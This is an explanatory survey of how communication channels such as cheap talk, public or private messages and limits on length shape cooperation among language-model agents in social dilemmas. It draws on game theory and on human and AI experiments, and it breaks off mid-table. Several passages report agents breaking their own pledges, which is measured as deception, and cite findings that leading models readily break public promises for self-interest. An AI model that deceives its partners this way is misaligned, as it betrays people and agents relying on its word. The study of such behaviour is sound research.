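# How communication channels affect cooperation among language-model agents

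## Shared resources, self-interest and the channels between agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text likely to follow it. It becomes an agent when developers give it a goal, a memory of what has happened and the ability to act repeatedly. For example, it might run some code or change a calendar, look at the result and act again. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by the AI company Anthropic, describes agents more briefly as language models using tools in a loop.

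Language-model agents increasingly work for different people who share a resource. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gives a codebase, a calendar and a budget as examples, and studies such cases in simulated workplaces. In one, four to sixteen researchers each have an agent, and the agents share an overnight computing allowance that is too small to run everyone's jobs. An agent that takes as much as its user wants is doing what its user asked, but if every agent does this, the most important jobs may never finish.

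Whether agents in this position hold back may depend on whether they can talk to each other, who hears them and how much they can say. A channel is any means by which one agent's message reaches another. Channels are of practical interest in large part because they are easy to change. An engineer can add or remove a group chat without retraining any model.

### What a message is to an agent

A model works only from its context, the text that the surrounding software gives it each time it runs. The context contains the agent's instructions, the history so far, the results of earlier actions and any outside data the agent has looked up. Its size is measured in tokens, which are pieces of text about as long as a short word. A message from another agent is more text in the context, which the model reads before it acts.

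*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) includes the prompts used in its experiment. Two agents play ten rounds of a game in which each picks A or B. At the start of each round, the program asks each agent for one short sentence and withholds both until both agents have answered. It then adds each agent's sentence to the other's context, under a line announcing a message from the counterpart, and asks each agent for a letter. The payoffs and options are the same as in the version without messages.

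The standing instructions differ, though. Agents in the talking version also read several paragraphs that describe messages as tools for influencing behaviour and warn that the counterpart may not do what it says. Comparing talk with silence therefore also compares two sets of instructions, which could account for some of any difference between the versions.

Agents can also lose messages as their context fills with other material. Anthropic reports that models recall details less accurately as the context grows, and that software for long tasks often replaces the older history with a summary. A promise made a hundred steps earlier may be gone by the time it matters, unless the summary kept it.

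### Social dilemmas

The psychologist Robyn Dawes, in *Social Dilemmas* (1980), defined a social dilemma as a situation in which each individual gets a higher payoff for defecting than for cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone is better off if all cooperate than if all defect.

The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma. A prosecutor holds two suspects apart and offers each the chance to confess. If only one confesses, that suspect goes free and the other gets the maximum sentence. If both confess, they get moderate sentences, and if neither does, they get the minimum. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, yet both would do better if they both kept quiet than if they both confessed.

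Experimenters replace the prison sentences with points. In the version that Lorè and colleagues gave their agents, A is the cooperative choice and B the selfish one. Two players who both choose A get 3 points each, and two who both choose B get 1 each. If they differ, the one who chose B gets 5 and the other gets 0. A player therefore always earns more by choosing B, getting 5 points instead of 3 if the other player chooses A, and 1 instead of 0 if the other chooses B. But if both players reason this way, they get 1 point each instead of the 3 each they would have got by both choosing A.

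With more than two players the usual test is the public goods game. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, ran it with five agents. Each agent receives 20 tokens a round and decides how many to pay into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and splits it equally among all five, including those who paid nothing:

payoff = (20 − own payment) + 1.6 × (sum of all five payments) ÷ 5

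Each token an agent contributes becomes 1.6 tokens, which are split equally among the five agents. The contributor gets back 0.32, a net loss of 0.68, while the other four gain 0.32 each. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20 tokens. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 100 grows to 160 and each agent gets 32. If one agent keeps its 20 while the other four contribute everything, the pool of 80 grows to 128 and each share is 25.6. The four contributors end the round with 25.6 tokens each and the free rider with 45.6.

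The dilemma exists only when the multiplier is between 1 and the number of players. Below 1, contributing destroys value, so nobody should do it. In a group of five, a multiplier above 5 returns more than one token to the giver for each token contributed, so even a perfectly selfish agent should contribute.

Dawes calls games of this kind "give some" games and distinguishes them from "take some" games. In his example of a take-some game, three players each hold up a red or a blue poker chip. A blue chip earns its holder $1. A red chip earns its holder $3 but fines every player $1, including the holder. Switching from blue to red therefore gains a player $1 and costs each of the other two $1. If all three choose blue, each gets $1, but if all three choose red, each gets nothing. A commons dilemma is a take-some problem that unfolds over time, in which the shared resource regrows after moderate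 use and collapses after heavy use. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) includes a dilemma of this kind, in which simulated fishers share a lake.

These definitions concern the payoffs on offer, but a player may care about other things. Dawes stresses that people with a conscience, or with some concern for others, can face payoffs that define a dilemma without experiencing one. What a player cares about is, if anything, harder to determine for language models. Seyedin and colleagues gave all their agents the same goal, to maximise their own earnings. With no messages and no punishment, groups made up of copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 still contributed half their tokens on average, while groups of Alibaba's Qwen Plus contributed nothing. A communication channel has less room to increase cooperation among agents that already cooperate without one, so the baseline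 without messages matters as much as the result with them.

### Coordination games, and why talk does different work there

In a coordination game, players do best by matching each other, and the difficulty is knowing what the others will do. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, describe two colleagues who want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants. Neither has any reason to deceive the other, so one sentence is enough to get them to the same place.

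The stag hunt is a riskier coordination game. Two hunters can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch rabbits alone. Lorè and colleagues used the same four payoffs as in their prisoner's dilemma but swapped the 5 and the 3. Two players who both choose A get 5 each, and a player who chooses B against an A gets 3. As before, choosing B against a B earns 1, and choosing A against a B earns 0. With this swap, an agent that is sure its partner will choose A does best to choose A as well, and only doubt about the partner makes B attractive.

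The messages in nearly all of these experiments are what economists call cheap talk: they are free to send, bind nobody and don't change the payoffs. Suppose one player announces that it will cooperate and the other believes it completely. In the stag hunt, this belief gives the listener a good reason to cooperate too, since A then earns 5 points and B only 3. In the prisoner's dilemma, the listener still earns more by defecting, since B earns 5 points and A only 3.

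When cooperation rises after agents start talking, the information they exchange is enough to explain the rise in a coordination game, but in a dilemma there must be another cause, perhaps the prospect of later rounds, a disposition to keep one's word, or a model's tendency to go along with whatever text it has just read. Real shared resources usually involve both problems. Fishers on a lake have to limit their catch, which is a dilemma, and also settle who takes how much, which is closer to a coordination problem.

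### How channels differ

Setups differ first in whether agents have a channel at all, and then in who receives the messages. Every member of the group sees a public message, while only the named recipient sees a private one. This can also change how much information agents receive. For example, in a group of five, one public message reaches four partners, while one private message reaches one.

The experiments differ in when agents communicate. In Lorè and colleagues' two-player games, the agents read each other's sentence before they choose. In Piatti and colleagues' lake simulation, agents choose their catch privately, the program then reveals what each one took, and only after that do they talk. Discussion can therefore affect only later catches, and agents always choose their first catch before any discussion. The timing in the public goods experiment is less clear. Seyedin and colleagues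 describe messages as coming before each contribution, but the abbreviated prompt they print has agents give both in a single reply. If the software collected them that way, a message could not affect contributions until the following round.

Messages also vary widely in length and form. The lake agents hold a free conversation, while the two-player agents get one sentence of about 20 tokens. That limit appears in the prompt, but the software does not enforce it. The prompt also forbids the two-player agents to disclose which action they will take. This rule probably matters more than the word count because it excludes the most obvious use of the channel, promising to choose A.

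Finally, channels differ in what they reveal about the sender and what record they leave. Seyedin and colleagues identified agents only by number in most of their experiments, but in one they also revealed which company's model each agent used. Each agent's context kept all past public messages and all private messages addressed to it, so the agent could check an old promise against later conduct. In one of Paliskara and colleagues' workplaces, agents talk through comments on proposed code changes, and these comments leave a written record.

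Experimenters tend to use five standard conditions, and each of them settles only some of these features.

| Condition | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | No agent can address another | What agents see of each other's actions |
| Cheap talk | Messages are free and bind nobody | Audience, length, record |
| Public forum | Every member sees every message | Timing, length, whether statements bind |
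| Private messages | Only the named recipient sees the message | Timing, length, how many an agent may send |
| Limited bandwidth | A cap on the number, length or form of messages | Audience, timing, record |

The conditions overlap because "cheap talk" refers to whether a message is binding, while "public" refers to who can read it. Messages in a public forum are also cheap talk if nobody has to keep their promises. The one-sentence exchange of Lorè and colleagues is both cheap talk and limited bandwidth, and with only two players, there is no difference between public and private messages. Two experiments on "communication" may therefore have tested channels with little in common.

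### What silent agents still know

Agents that cannot message each other can still exchange information through an implicit channel, meaning visible actions or shared records. In the silent version of the two-player games, each agent reads what its partner did in every earlier round. Paliskara and colleagues compare three arrangements: a silent team, in which each user has a separate agent and the agents cannot message each other; a peer-to-peer team, in which they can; and a coordinator, a single agent that serves every user. In their simulated clinic, even the silent team writes to shared patient notes and books into a shared calendar, and one agent can learn a lot from another's entries.

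How much agents can learn about each other's conduct without a channel depends on the experiment's design. When Seyedin and colleagues put a manager over the group, the manager sees each agent's contribution and the others see only the total. From a low total, they can infer that somebody is free-riding, but not who. "No communication" can thus mean anything from seeing almost nothing of what others do to seeing a full record of it, and a channel has more to add in the first case.

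### Measuring cooperation

Piatti and colleagues use two measures of whether a commons lasts. Survival time is the number of months before the stock collapses, and survival rate is the share of runs that reach the full twelve months. They also measure over-usage, the share of harvesting decisions above the sustainable threshold, which is the most that agents can take without leaving a smaller stock the next month. Their other measures are how much the agents took in total, how close that came to the possible maximum and how evenly they divided it. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, a 2026 paper, uses five of these measures.

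 The agents in that paper fish in the same simulation, in groups of three or five.

Survival time and over-usage can rank models differently. In Piatti and colleagues' main comparison, Qwen-110B sustained the resource for 4.5 months on average, longer than any other model with downloadable weights, but it also had the highest over-usage of all the models, at 47%. Models that exhausted the resource in the first month had lower over-usage, partly because they had so little time to overuse it.

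Paliskara and colleagues score results instead of conduct, usually as a percentage of the best outcome the group could have reached. This is closer to what users care about, but it makes motive harder to infer, because a team can score badly if its agents were greedy or if most of them never did anything.

When agents make promises, researchers can compare them with what the agents then do. Seyedin and colleagues use a second language model to extract what each public message says about the coming contribution, and flag a deception when the gap between the stated and actual amounts exceeds 5 tokens or 25% of the stated amount. Explicit numbers are easy to classify, but the model has to assign a figure to vague messages, and it treats a general statement of support for cooperation as a pledge of about 17.5 tokens. An agent that makes such a statement and then contributes 10 tokens would count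 as deceptive, which seems harsh. The deception rate also covers only messages that contain a promise, so an agent can avoid being flagged by never making one.

The most common measure is the cooperation rate, the share of decisions that count as cooperative. This is unambiguous when agents choose between two options, but when they choose an amount, researchers have to decide how much counts as cooperation. Seyedin and colleagues count any contribution above zero.

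The cooperation rate can hide large differences in how much agents contribute, as an invented example shows. If every agent in the earlier five-player game contributes 2 tokens, the cooperation rate is 100%, but each agent finishes the round with 21.2 tokens, only 1.2 more than if nobody had contributed. If a channel is then opened and every agent contributes 18, each finishes with 30.8, and the cooperation rate is still 100%. In a third group, four agents contribute all 20 tokens and the fifth contributes nothing. That group averages 29.6 tokens per agent, far more than the first, but its cooperation rate is only 80%.

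The same thing happened in the actual experiment, where groups of Claude agents had a cooperation rate of 100% both without messages and with public ones. Their mean contribution, however, doubled from 10 tokens without messages to 20 with public ones. By the payoff formula, that raises average earnings from 26 tokens a round to the maximum of 32, a gain that the cooperation rate alone does not show.

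## What game theory predicts about costless talk

Game theory usually assumes players who care only about their own earnings and work out how to maximise them. Among such players, talk should have no effect in a dilemma played for a single round. It might have an effect over many rounds, depending largely on what the players can see of each other and who hears their messages.

### A single round

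In the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by choosing B than A, whatever the partner does. A message can change what the player expects the partner to do, but not the payoffs, so in a game played once no message can make A the better choice. A convincing promise to choose A makes defection more tempting, because B's advantage is 2 points if the partner chooses A but only 1 point if the partner chooses B.

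A promise to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma doesn't change the payoffs, so the speaker has no reason to keep it. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for a statement about one's own plans. The statement is self-committing if a speaker who expects the listener to believe it has a reason to carry it out. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The promise fails both tests, because the speaker gains by defecting whatever the partner does and wants the partner to cooperate whatever the speaker plans to do.

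Textbooks put the two prisoners in separate cells, even though game theory predicts that letting them talk would not change what they do. Farrell and Rabin suggest two reasons why separating them might matter. Real prisoners could threaten each other, which changes the payoffs. Real people also often seem to want to cooperate if the other person does, which turns the dilemma into a coordination game.

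### Messages that nobody heeds

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Every game with cheap talk has what economists call a babbling equilibrium, in which the messages mean nothing. The listener ignores all messages, so the speaker has no reason to prefer one over another, and because the speaker chooses them arbitrarily, the listener loses nothing by ignoring them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), which translates game theory into the vocabulary of machine learning, describes this equilibrium as a channel the agents ignore.

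Babbling is possible even when nobody has a reason to lie. In one of Farrell and Rabin's examples, a company has a demanding job and an easy one, and only the applicant, Sally, knows whether her ability is high or low. Both sides want her in the job that suits her. She could tell the company her ability, but it is also an equilibrium for the company to ignore whatever she says and give her the easy job. Farrell and Rabin call this absurd among people who share a language. Listeners normally start from the literal meaning and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Language models learn from human text, so they should at least be able to understand the literal meaning.

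### The stag hunt and Aumann's objection

In the stag hunt, where the 5 and the 3 are swapped, a player's best choice does depend on what they expect the partner to do. If the player thinks the partner will choose A with probability p, choosing A earns 5p on average and choosing B earns 3p + (1 − p), or 1 + 2p. A is therefore better when p is above one-third. A message that raises the player's estimate of p from 20% to 50% changes the best choice from B to A without changing any payoff.

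This stag hunt is easy, though, because a player who has no idea what the partner will do, and so puts p at one-half, already does better with A. Talk matters more in the version that the game theorist Robert Aumann used in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), where two stag hunters get 9 each, two rabbit hunters get 7 each, and a lone rabbit hunter gets 8 while the abandoned stag hunter gets 0. In that version, hunting stag is the better choice only if the partner is more than seven-eighths likely to do the same.

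Cooperation in a larger group also requires each member to be more reliable. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four language-model agents play a stag hunt in which the stag is worth 10 points to each agent if all four hunt it, and a hare is always worth 3. An agent should hunt the stag if it thinks there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will. If the others decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least about 67% likely to hunt the stag.

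Aumann argued that in his version of the stag hunt, a listener learns nothing from a promise to hunt stag, because honest and dishonest players would both make it. A player who secretly plans to hunt rabbits gets 8 if the partner hunts stag and 7 otherwise, so this player also wants the partner to believe the promise. In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the promise is self-committing but not self-signaling.

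The objection also applies to the stag hunt that Lorè and colleagues gave their agents. An agent that chooses B gets 3 points if its partner chooses A and only 1 if the partner chooses B, so it has a motive to mislead its partner. The objection does not apply to the stag hunt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, where a hare hunter gets 3 points whatever the others do and so gains nothing by misleading them.

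Farrell and Rabin accept the logic but suspect that talk will still do much to help the hunters cooperate. A speaker who expects the listener to believe the promise does best by keeping it. *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) also quotes Farrell's point that Aumann's criticism is compelling if players choose their move before their message, but much less clear if they speak before choosing. Charness adds that in one theoretical model, even a slight dislike of lying is enough for both players to hunt stag. Experiments with people have had mixed results. Charness found that messages worked well when the sender spoke before choosing, while *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* found that agreements were fragile, as Aumann predicted.

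Lorè and colleagues' agents speak before they act, which is the order that favours talk. But an agent that reasons at length before writing anything may already have chosen its move.

### When the game goes on

Repetition can make cooperation worthwhile in a dilemma because a player who defects now may pay for it later. Let δ be the weight a player puts on the next round relative to the current one. It can stand for patience or for the chance that there will be a next round at all. Suppose that both players choose A until somebody chooses B, and B for ever after, a plan known as a trigger strategy. With the payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player compares:

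keep cooperating: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 ÷ (1 − δ)

defect now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ ÷ (1 − δ)

Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives 3 for cooperating and 5 − 4δ for defecting, so cooperation holds if δ is at least 0.5. If δ is the chance of another round, the game only has to last two rounds on average. The five-player public goods game needs a slightly higher δ. An agent that stops contributing gets 45.6 tokens instead of 32 in that round, a gain of 13.6, but then loses 12 a round if the others stop too. Stopping leaves it worse off overall when δ is above about 0.53.

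Players are less likely to cooperate if they know which round is last. They will defect in that round because nothing comes after it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so they will defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Lorè and colleagues did not tell their agents when the game would end, so the argument doesn't apply to that experiment.

Patience makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it, since defecting in every round is still an equilibrium. Suppose δ is 0.8 and each player will either follow the trigger strategy or always defect. Two trigger players earn 15 points each over the whole game, and two defectors earn 5 each. If the two types meet, the defector earns 9 and the trigger player 4. These payoffs make the choice of strategy a stag hunt. A player should expect to earn more from the trigger strategy if they think the probability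 that their partner will follow it is above one-seventh. This threshold rises to one-half when δ is 0.6, and at 0.5 the player would have to be certain.

Talk can therefore give players in a repeated dilemma enough confidence in each other to start cooperating, as it does in a stag hunt. Aumann's objection also applies. Farrell and Rabin imagine one of two competing firms proposing that both cut their output to raise prices. The firm would like its rival to cut output even if it plans to cheat, just as the defector above would rather meet a trigger player and earn 9 than meet another defector and earn 5. The proposal would be self-signaling only if the punishment left a cheat worse off than if nobody had ever cooperated.

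Players who both want to cooperate may also disagree about the terms. In Farrell and Rabin's example, a couple choosing between the opera and a prize fight want to spend the evening together, but each prefers a different event. If they announce their plans simultaneously and each names their own favourite, they still haven't agreed on where to go. Haggling can use up much of the gain from cooperating, and a fixed convention may then serve them better than conversation. Agents dividing a catch or a budget face the same problem, which is a reason to expect several rounds of talk, or one recognised speaker, to work better than a single simultaneous exchange.

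### Reporting what others did

A trigger strategy works only if players notice defection. In *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion*, Kandori and Matsushima (1998) study players who each get their own imperfect evidence. Their leading example is firms that may secretly undercut an agreed price. A firm sees only its own sales, which can fall because a rival cheated or because demand was weak. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which players voluntarily report what they observed and can sustain cooperation if they are patient enough. Compte published similar results in the same year. In both models the reports are public and simultaneous.

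*Private Monitoring and Communication in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2021) shows why players might report their private signals truthfully. In its simplest example, each player receives occasional signals at the same rate whether or not the partner cooperates, so one player's signals alone reveal nothing about the partner's behavior. But the two players' signals disagree ten times as often when somebody defects, so the players can compare reports and treat a mismatch as evidence of defection. A player who has received a signal knows that the partner probably received one too, so the honest report is the one most likely to match. Permanent defection is the only equilibrium without messages, but with them, players who can adjust their actions quickly enough can get about 89% of the payoff from full cooperation.

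Sugaya (2011) proved that cooperation is generally possible under private observation without cheap talk, provided that each player can receive enough different signals. That result applies to extremely patient players, who can communicate slowly through their actions. *Communication and cooperation in repeated games* (Awaya and Krishna, 2019) identifies conditions under which nearly efficient cooperation does require talk when players' patience is fixed. Deployed agents with a limited number of steps look more like this second case.

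Private conversation can help a whole community cooperate. In *Communication and Community Enforcement* (2021), players meet random partners, seldom meet the same one again, and know that a few people never cooperate. Cooperation fails if they can't speak, but talk within each pair restores it. But private talk is useless in the conflict model of *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025), where messages are free and leave no public record. Every type of sender prefers whichever messages make the receiver more likely to cooperate, so the messages can't reveal the sender's type.

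### Public and private messages

Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, ask when a speaker who knows a fact will be honest about it to two listeners. For each possible state of the world, they consider how much the speaker gains or loses with each listener by telling the truth instead of lying. The speaker is credible to a listener in private only if honesty with that listener never leaves the speaker worse off. A public statement goes to both listeners at once, so only the sum of the two amounts must never be negative.

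A firm may want its lenders to think profits are high and its union to think they are low. In an invented example, when profits are high, the firm gains 3 from being honest with the lenders and loses 1 from being honest with the union. When profits are low, it loses 1 with the lenders and gains 3 with the union. In private, the firm would lie to the lenders when profits are low and to the union when profits are high, so neither should believe it. If it speaks to both in public, honesty gains it a net 2 whether profits are high or low, so both can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

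Adding a second listener can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. If the speaker always gains 1 from being believed by one listener but always loses 3 from being believed by the other, the speaker will be truthful to the first in private and uninformative in public. Farrell and Gibbons mention letters of recommendation, which may be less honest if the writer knows the candidate will read them. Their theory therefore doesn't support a general preference for public channels. If speakers can prove what they say, mutual discipline can't occur, according to *Lobbying with two audiences*, but a speaker might still disclose everything to each listener in private and not in public.

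Their model is about facts, and it transfers poorly to promises in a dilemma. An agent that plans to overfish wants every other agent to believe it will hold back. It has the same reason to mislead each listener, so a larger audience increases the temptation to lie instead of offsetting it. Public promises have a different advantage in repeated play, because everyone hears the same words and can compare them with what the speaker does next, whereas an agent using private messages can promise different things to different partners.

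### How much a biased speaker can convey

Agents that share a resource often know things the others don't, such as how urgently a user needs it, and have a reason to exaggerate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analyse a speaker who knows a number and a listener who acts on what the speaker reports. They show that in equilibrium the speaker reveals only which of several ranges contains the number, and that the listener learns more when their interests are more closely aligned.

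*Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), a set of MIT course slides, gives an example that can be checked by hand. The speaker knows a number that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The listener wants to match it, and the speaker wants the listener to go 0.1 higher. Exact reports aren't credible, because a speaker who knew the number was 0.5 would say 0.6. But suppose the only usable words are "low", for anything up to 0.3, and "high", for anything above it. The listener answers "low" with 0.15 and "high" with 0.65, the middle of each range. A speaker whose number is exactly 0.3 wants an answer of 0.4, which is 0.25 from both, so either word is equally good. Anyone below 0.3 prefers "low" and anyone above prefers "high". A speaker below 0.3 could still exaggerate by saying "high", but the listener's answer would then be too far above the one the speaker wants.

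Three ranges don't work with a bias of 0.1. Halving the bias to 0.05 allows three, cutting it to 0.01 allows seven, and at 0.25 or more the speaker can convey nothing. A limit on message length should therefore do little harm when interests conflict sharply, because the speaker couldn't have used the extra words. Extra turns can help, though. Wolitzky describes a back-and-forth exchange, with an element of chance, that leaves both sides better off than the best single message when the bias is 0.1.

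### The predictions, and where language models may depart from them

| Situation | Prediction for self-interested players |
|---|---|
| Dilemma played once or with a known last round | No channel raises cooperation |
| Stag hunt | Talk helps if players would otherwise doubt each other, less surely if a defector gains from being trusted |
| Dilemma with no known end | Talk can help patient players, but defection remains possible |
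| Others' conduct is hard to see | Talk helps more, because players can compare reports |
| One player knows something the others need | Reports get vaguer as interests diverge |
| Public instead of private messages | Better or worse, depending on the speaker's temptations |

The first prediction is by far the easiest to refute. For repeated dilemmas, the theory allows so many outcomes that almost no experimental result could contradict it.

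Lorè and colleagues point out that neither this theory nor the experiments with people determine what to expect of language models. An agent may not pursue the goal its instructions give it. The prompt in *Byzantine Cheap Talk* makes an agent's personal score its sole objective, but in *Cooperate to Compete* (2026), O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues note a tension between a model's training as a helpful assistant and the demands of competition. If that training also makes a model averse to lying, its messages are no longer strictly cheap talk. A slight aversion might be enough to make an agent keep its promises in a stag hunt, but in the one-round prisoner's dilemma it would have to outweigh the 2 points gained by breaking a promise to a cooperative partner. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises out of self-interest, which suggests that the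 aversion is often too weak. *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests a separate matter, honesty about facts, using Sobel and Crawford's equilibrium as the benchmark.

The dominance argument also treats the partner's choice as fixed. Two copies of the same model, reading almost the same prompt, may tend to make the same choice. If they were certain to, the only possible outcomes would be 3 points each or 1 point each, and a selfish agent would cooperate. Making the two prompts more or less similar, as talk can do, might then by itself raise or lower cooperation.

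Agents also may not calculate at all. Lorè and colleagues found that small models without messages often switched back and forth between A and B, even in games where one option is always better. In *Exploration enhances cooperation in the multi-agent communication system*, Song, Shen and colleagues (2026) simulate players who mostly copy successful neighbours instead of calculating. Cheap talk sustains cooperation in their one-round dilemma when each player interacts with about four neighbours, because cooperators form clusters, but it fails when everyone interacts with everyone. In a population like that, the pattern of connections could affect cooperation more than the agents' messages do.

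## Experiments with people, and between people and AI

Among people, talk alone usually raises cooperation in a dilemma played once. Experimenters have known this since the late 1950s, although game theory predicts that it cannot happen. In *Beyond Markets and States*, her Nobel lecture on shared resources, Ostrom (2009) reports that isolated, anonymous people take too much from a common stock, and that letting them talk reduces this and raises their joint earnings.

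### How much talk helps

Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, pooled 45 measurements of the effect of communication on cooperation and found an average increase of 1.01 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people in the same condition differ from each other. If cooperation follows a bell curve, this means the average person who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who couldn't.

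Balliet found a much larger effect for face-to-face discussion (1.21) than for written messages (0.46). Communication increased cooperation more in larger groups. Balliet detected no difference between talking before a repeated game and talking during it.

*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) uses a much larger collection of studies, covering six decades. One part of the analysis compares 2,340 average cooperation rates from 229,528 people. Another uses only comparisons made within a single study, which are more trustworthy because the two conditions share a laboratory and a game. Across 191 such comparisons from 76 studies, the average effect of communication is 0.46, compared with 0.60 for letting players punish each other. The communication effect is less than half of Balliet's earlier overall figure and the same as his figure for written messages. It may be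 lower than the overall figure because typed messages have become more common in experiments, though the two analyses may also include different studies.

The effect varies widely around this average. By the same analysis, the effect in a new experiment will probably fall between −0.69 and 1.62. If effects follow a bell curve, talk would lower cooperation in roughly one setting in five. *Communication, Commitment, and Deception in Social Dilemmas* (Camera, Casari and Bigoni, 2010) describes one such setting, in which strangers made public statements before playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Some forms of communication didn't help, and cooperation was lower when players could publicly commit to an action.

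Talk also helped more when players' interests were less aligned, although theory predicts the opposite. Jin and colleagues measure alignment by dividing the gain from mutual cooperation by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this index is (3 − 1) ÷ (5 − 0), or 0.4. Each rise of 0.1 in the index is associated with a fall of about 0.1 in the effect of talk. Talk likewise made more difference in ordinary public goods games than in versions where the group has to reach a threshold, which are closer to coordination games. This may be partly because people with similar interests already cooperate without talking, so there is less cooperation to gain. But talk can matter a lot in a coordination game. In *Communication increases cooperation among students in a coordination game* (2025), pairs playing a stag hunt got better at hunting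 the stag together only if they could communicate.

Across studies, people cooperated more when messages went both ways, while one-way messages had no clear effect compared with no messages. Larger groups generally cooperated less, by 0.35 standard deviations, so they had more to gain from a communication channel.

### Agreements about a commons

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people who share a resource can keep agreements that no outside authority enforces. In this type of experiment, each participant divides tokens between two markets. One pays a fixed return per token. The other represents a shared resource, such as a fishery or pasture, and its return per token falls as the group invests more in it.

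In an invented example, four players hold ten tokens each. A token earns 5 cents in the private market and 25 − X cents in the shared one, where X is the number of tokens the whole group puts there. The shared market earns the group X × (20 − X) cents more than the private one would, which peaks at 100 cents when X is 10. But if three players put in 4 tokens each, the fourth earns most by putting in 4 as well. X is then 16 and the group gets 64 extra cents, or 64% of the achievable yield. Researchers score groups by this percentage. If X reaches 20, the extra income disappears.

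Ostrom and colleagues compared groups that could talk once, talk repeatedly, fine each other repeatedly without talking, or talk once and then fine each other repeatedly. A single discussion raised the yield, and repeated discussion raised it further. Fines alone did poorly because players paid to fine each other, and these costs used up what the group gained from restraint. Groups that talked once and then used fines did better than groups that only talked once.

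*Communication trumps penalties in new study of social-ecological systems* (2010) covers a later experiment by Ostrom and others, in which participants steered avatars around a screen to collect tokens. Its headline puts communication ahead of penalties, while penalties came out ahead in Jin and colleagues' averages. Both can be right, since what players spend on punishing each other is subtracted from a net yield but isn't counted in a cooperation rate.

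The advantage of repeated discussion is harder to reconcile with Balliet's finding that timing made no difference. Agreements in a commons may take more discussion to maintain than a promise to choose A, because players have to work out a safe total and divide it, and small overruns are easy to excuse.

### Faces, chat rooms and bare numbers

The closest test of channel form with human participants is *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, by Olivier Bochet, Talbot Page and Louis Putterman (2006). They gave groups in a public goods game one of three channels for non-binding communication: face-to-face discussion, an anonymous chat room, or an exchange of numbers standing for possible contributions.

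The chat room worked almost as well as meeting in person, even though players could not see or hear each other and did not know who was typing. Letting players send only numbers had no overall effect on contributions. These players could announce a full contribution, but could not say that it depended on the others, ask why somebody had given less last time, or object to a bad proposal.

If a good chat room recovers nearly all of the benefit of talking face to face, much of the gap Balliet found between face-to-face and written messages may come from written channels that were too restricted for a real discussion. This is encouraging for language-model agents, which cannot meet face to face. It also suggests that limiting the length of messages would do less harm than restricting what they may contain.

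### Why talk works on people

The effect of communication on cooperation is much better established than its cause. *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas* (Hoenow and Pourviseh, 2024), which reports a public goods game with 216 villagers, describes the exact mechanisms as still largely unclear. People may feel bound by their promises or come to think of themselves as a group. They may also understand the game better after discussing it, or learn what the others intend to do.

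In 1977, Dawes worked with Jeanne McTavish and Harriet Shaklee on an experiment in which some groups discussed an unrelated topic before a commons dilemma. Those groups defected nearly as often as silent ones, while groups that discussed the dilemma defected far less. This suggests that contact alone does not create a group identity.

In Bochet, Page and Putterman's experiment, players could state their intentions clearly by sending numbers, but these messages did not increase cooperation. This suggests that knowing what others intend is not enough to produce cooperation. The result fits the prediction for a dilemma, though numerical messages might still help in a stag hunt.

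Better understanding of the game can't explain much of why communication increases cooperation in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, since a player who understands the game perfectly sees that defecting gives a higher payoff. It could matter more in a repeated game, where players may not have noticed that cooperation earns more over time, or in a commons where the best total is hard to calculate.

That leaves commitment as the strongest candidate, and it has direct support. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, cite work by Kerr and Kaufman-Gilliland (1994) showing that discussion reduces defection largely because people promise to cooperate and then keep their promises. Bicchieri (2002), in *Covenants without Swords*, also rejects group identity as the main cause, and argues that discussion activates social norms. The two views are close, since a promise matters to the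 listener because there is a norm of keeping promises.

However, communication may lead different people to cooperate for different reasons. Kitakaji, Hizen and Ohnuma (2025) let only some members of a group communicate. Self-interested people cooperated provided they took part in the communication themselves, as one would expect if they felt bound by their own promises. People who already cared about others cooperated more whether or not they took part, so something besides a personal promise must have influenced them.

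### Playing against a language model

Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, most of them against OpenAI's GPT-5.2. In each round, both players got 30 points if they both cooperated and 17 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector got 37 and the cooperator got nothing. The game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. Trigger strategies can sustain cooperation when that chance is at least 35%, so cooperating was a sensible choice even for selfish players.

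Each person played seven such games for money. Those playing with the model knew it was an AI, and the model kept no memory between games. Some participants could not send it messages, some chatted with it for up to three minutes before the first round of each game, and some chatted with it before every round. Another group chatted with a person instead before every round.

| Partner and channel | Rounds in which the participant cooperated | Rounds in which both players cooperated |
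|---|---|---|
| AI, no messages | 49% | 45% |
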